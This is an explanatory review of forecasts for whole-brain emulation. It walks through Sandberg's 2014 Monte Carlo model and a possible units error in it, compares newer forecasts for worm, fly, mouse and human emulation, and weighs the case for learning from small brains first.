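Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when a human brain emulation might arrive. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, so that the spread of the results reflects the uncertainty of the inputs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each with these steps:

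1. Draw a level of detail from a distribution centred near the roadmap's electrophysiology level, level 5, with a variance of one level.
2. Look up how many units that level has and how much computing each needs, and multiply them.
3. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
4. Draw a future trend for computing power per dollar, and find the year when the budget buys enough.
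5. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious scanning research begins. Add a random time for scanning to succeed, typically about ten years, and another, much more variable, for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.
6. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

The neuron count therefore enters the calculation only in the second step, as part of a fixed total for each level. On the roadmap's figures, with the arithmetic for level 4 corrected, moving one level up or down from level 5 changes the computing requirement a thousandfold. Sandberg did not vary the neuron count, and the calculation does not use brain volume.

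For the fourth step, Sandberg repeatedly resampled historical data on computing and fitted each sample with a curve that eventually levels off. In the resulting forecasts for 2100, the top of the 90 per cent range for computing power per dollar is about 10³⁷ times the bottom.

The table shows the main result and two variants. The dates leave out scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough.

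| Hardware trend | Scenarios that succeed | Median arrival | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, main dataset | 80% | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| Levels off, older dataset | 49% | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
| Keeps growing exponentially | all, eventually | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

The older dataset gives an earlier median but a more pessimistic forecast overall. Half of its scenarios never succeed, so only about a quarter of all its scenarios produce an emulation by 2059. The exponential curve gives the latest dates because it follows the slower long-term trend in computing instead of the faster growth after 2000. Switching to it moves the median by 51 years, about 60 times the ten-month shift caused by varying the neuron count across its range.

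In the main version of Sandberg's model, hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 per cent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. He warns that these shares depend heavily on the model, and describes its inputs as "the author's own guesses".

The paper also seems to contain a units error. It says that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which it roughly equates with modelling the brain's proteins. But 10²⁷ MIPS is 10³³ instructions per second, while the roadmap gives 10²⁶ FLOP/s for that level. It may be that only the label is wrong. If the calculation also mixed up the units, the model's estimate of the computing power needed is a million times too high and its dates for hardware are much too late.

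### Newer forecasts

Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 use much the same neuron counts but differ by most of a century. Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, extrapolated trends in supercomputers, cell classification, connectomics and recordings of brain activity. Schons used expert interviews as well as technological trends. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, not all of whom answered every question.

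| Forecast | Smallest brains | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | – | – | 2064 |
| Igarashi, 2025 | – | about 2034 | after 2044 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | 2029–2034 (fly or zebrafish larva) | 2030s | late 2040s |

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and "a few decades" for the human, but it draws on the same project as Schons.

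The forecasts describe different achievements. Igarashi predicts a simulation at the level of cells. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, without any one person's memories or personality. The survey was about a copy that behaves indistinguishably from the particular brain it was based on, which is much harder. This difference must account for some of the gap between the late 2040s and 2125.

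All the dates are also very uncertain. Schons's mouse and human forecasts each assume that emulation first succeeds in a smaller animal, then add ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. In the survey, the median respondent was 10 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2075 and 90 per cent by 2200. The available answers jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 is only approximate. The response rate was only 7 per cent among conference attendees and 12 per cent among memory researchers.

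The gap between the forecast dates for mouse and human brain emulation is more informative than the dates. A human brain has 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, which corresponds to 13 years of progress if computing speed triples every two years. Schons's forecasts are about 13 years apart, and Igarashi's are at least ten years apart. The survey's medians are 60 years apart, so the respondents probably expected problems that more computing power would not solve.

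Hardware now looks less likely to be the last requirement met than it did in 2014. Lu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues have each simulated 86 billion simple neurons. Feng and colleagues name the scarcity of detailed data as the first challenge for whole-brain simulation, and Schons likewise considers data for setting the neurons' parameters a bigger problem than computing. But hardware is less of a concern only if fairly simple neurons are enough. If emulation requires the roadmap's level 6, hardware could still be the last requirement met.

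Neuroscientists have not agreed on how much detail an emulation needs. In the survey, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on connections and synaptic strengths rather than on molecular details. A majority also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Both answers could be right, because a few proteins might reveal a synapse's strength. Scanning would then be more expensive, but the computer would not have to model every protein.

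### Learning from small brains

*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) proposed insects as an intermediate goal, partly because success would make mammalian projects seem less radical to funders. Zanichelli and colleagues give a more technical reason. They recommend a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers record the activity of a worm, fish or fly, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. Instead of guessing how much detail a model needs, modellers could include as much as possible, then remove one feature at a time and measure which omissions make the predictions worse.

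Schons estimates that such a programme for animals with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million. Early results are encouraging but narrow. Shiu and colleagues' fly model reproduced some responses involved in feeding and grooming, but most of the model brain was silent during the feeding test, and it did not learn or fly.

Mapping small brains could also show the cost per neuron, but that figure may not hold for larger brains. Schons expects another fly connectome to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars once proofreading is automated. If it cost $200,000, scaling by neuron count would give $100 million for a mouse, and scaling by volume would give $2.2 billion. Schons expects a mouse connectome after the first to cost less than either figure, only tens of millions, which would require large savings from scale or new methods. For the human brain, Schons multiplies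 the mouse's cost by 1,000, although the volume ratio is about 2,700.

The main argument against extrapolating concerns recordings of living brains. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) estimates that recording every neuron in a mouse at once is two decades to a century away. According to Schons, researchers could record about five cells 200 times a second in the 1980s and can now record a million cells 20 times a second. That is a 20,000-fold increase in data per second, although Schons gives it as 1,000-fold. Recording all 70 million mouse neurons 200 times a second would take another 700-fold increase, or about 26 years at the same pace, which is within the 2021 paper's range. But the pace may not last, because light scatters in deep tissue.

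Neuron number is a poor guide to how hard it is to record a brain's activity, even among small animals. The best recordings of *C. elegans* cover about half of its 300 or so neurons, and less than a third when the worm moves freely, because software cannot follow its twisting body, while recordings of zebrafish larvae cover tens of thousands. Schons notes that methods that work in one species often fail in another because the genetic tools are missing, the animal cannot be held still or its neurons lie too deep.

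Mapping transfers better, since slicing, imaging and tracing work much the same way in every brain. Mammalian neurons are longer and harder to trace, but this mainly adds cost. Different cell types are a more serious problem for the detail-first strategy. A fly emulation might work well with point neurons, while the large pyramidal cells of the mouse cortex might need several compartments each. Success in a fly would then set only a lower bound on the detail a mammal needs.

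The two sides agree on much. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that complete recordings of mammalian brains will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), says that mouse and human brains bring "challenges beyond sheer scale". The group proposes using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, then applying those rules to larger brains that researchers have mapped but only partly recorded. Schons calls this approach speculative and underexplored.

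The disagreement therefore depends on whether rules learned in a fish or fly hold in a mammal. Researchers could begin to test this without a complete mouse connectome by using rules fitted only to small animals to predict the recorded activity in the MICrONS sample from its wiring. Many of the sample's inputs come from outside it, which would limit the accuracy of any prediction, so a fair test would compare these rules with rules fitted to other mouse tissue and given the same incomplete inputs. If the small-animal rules did much worse, researchers would need to collect most of the functional data again in mice, and a cheap fly emulation would be little evidence that a mouse emulation would also be cheap.
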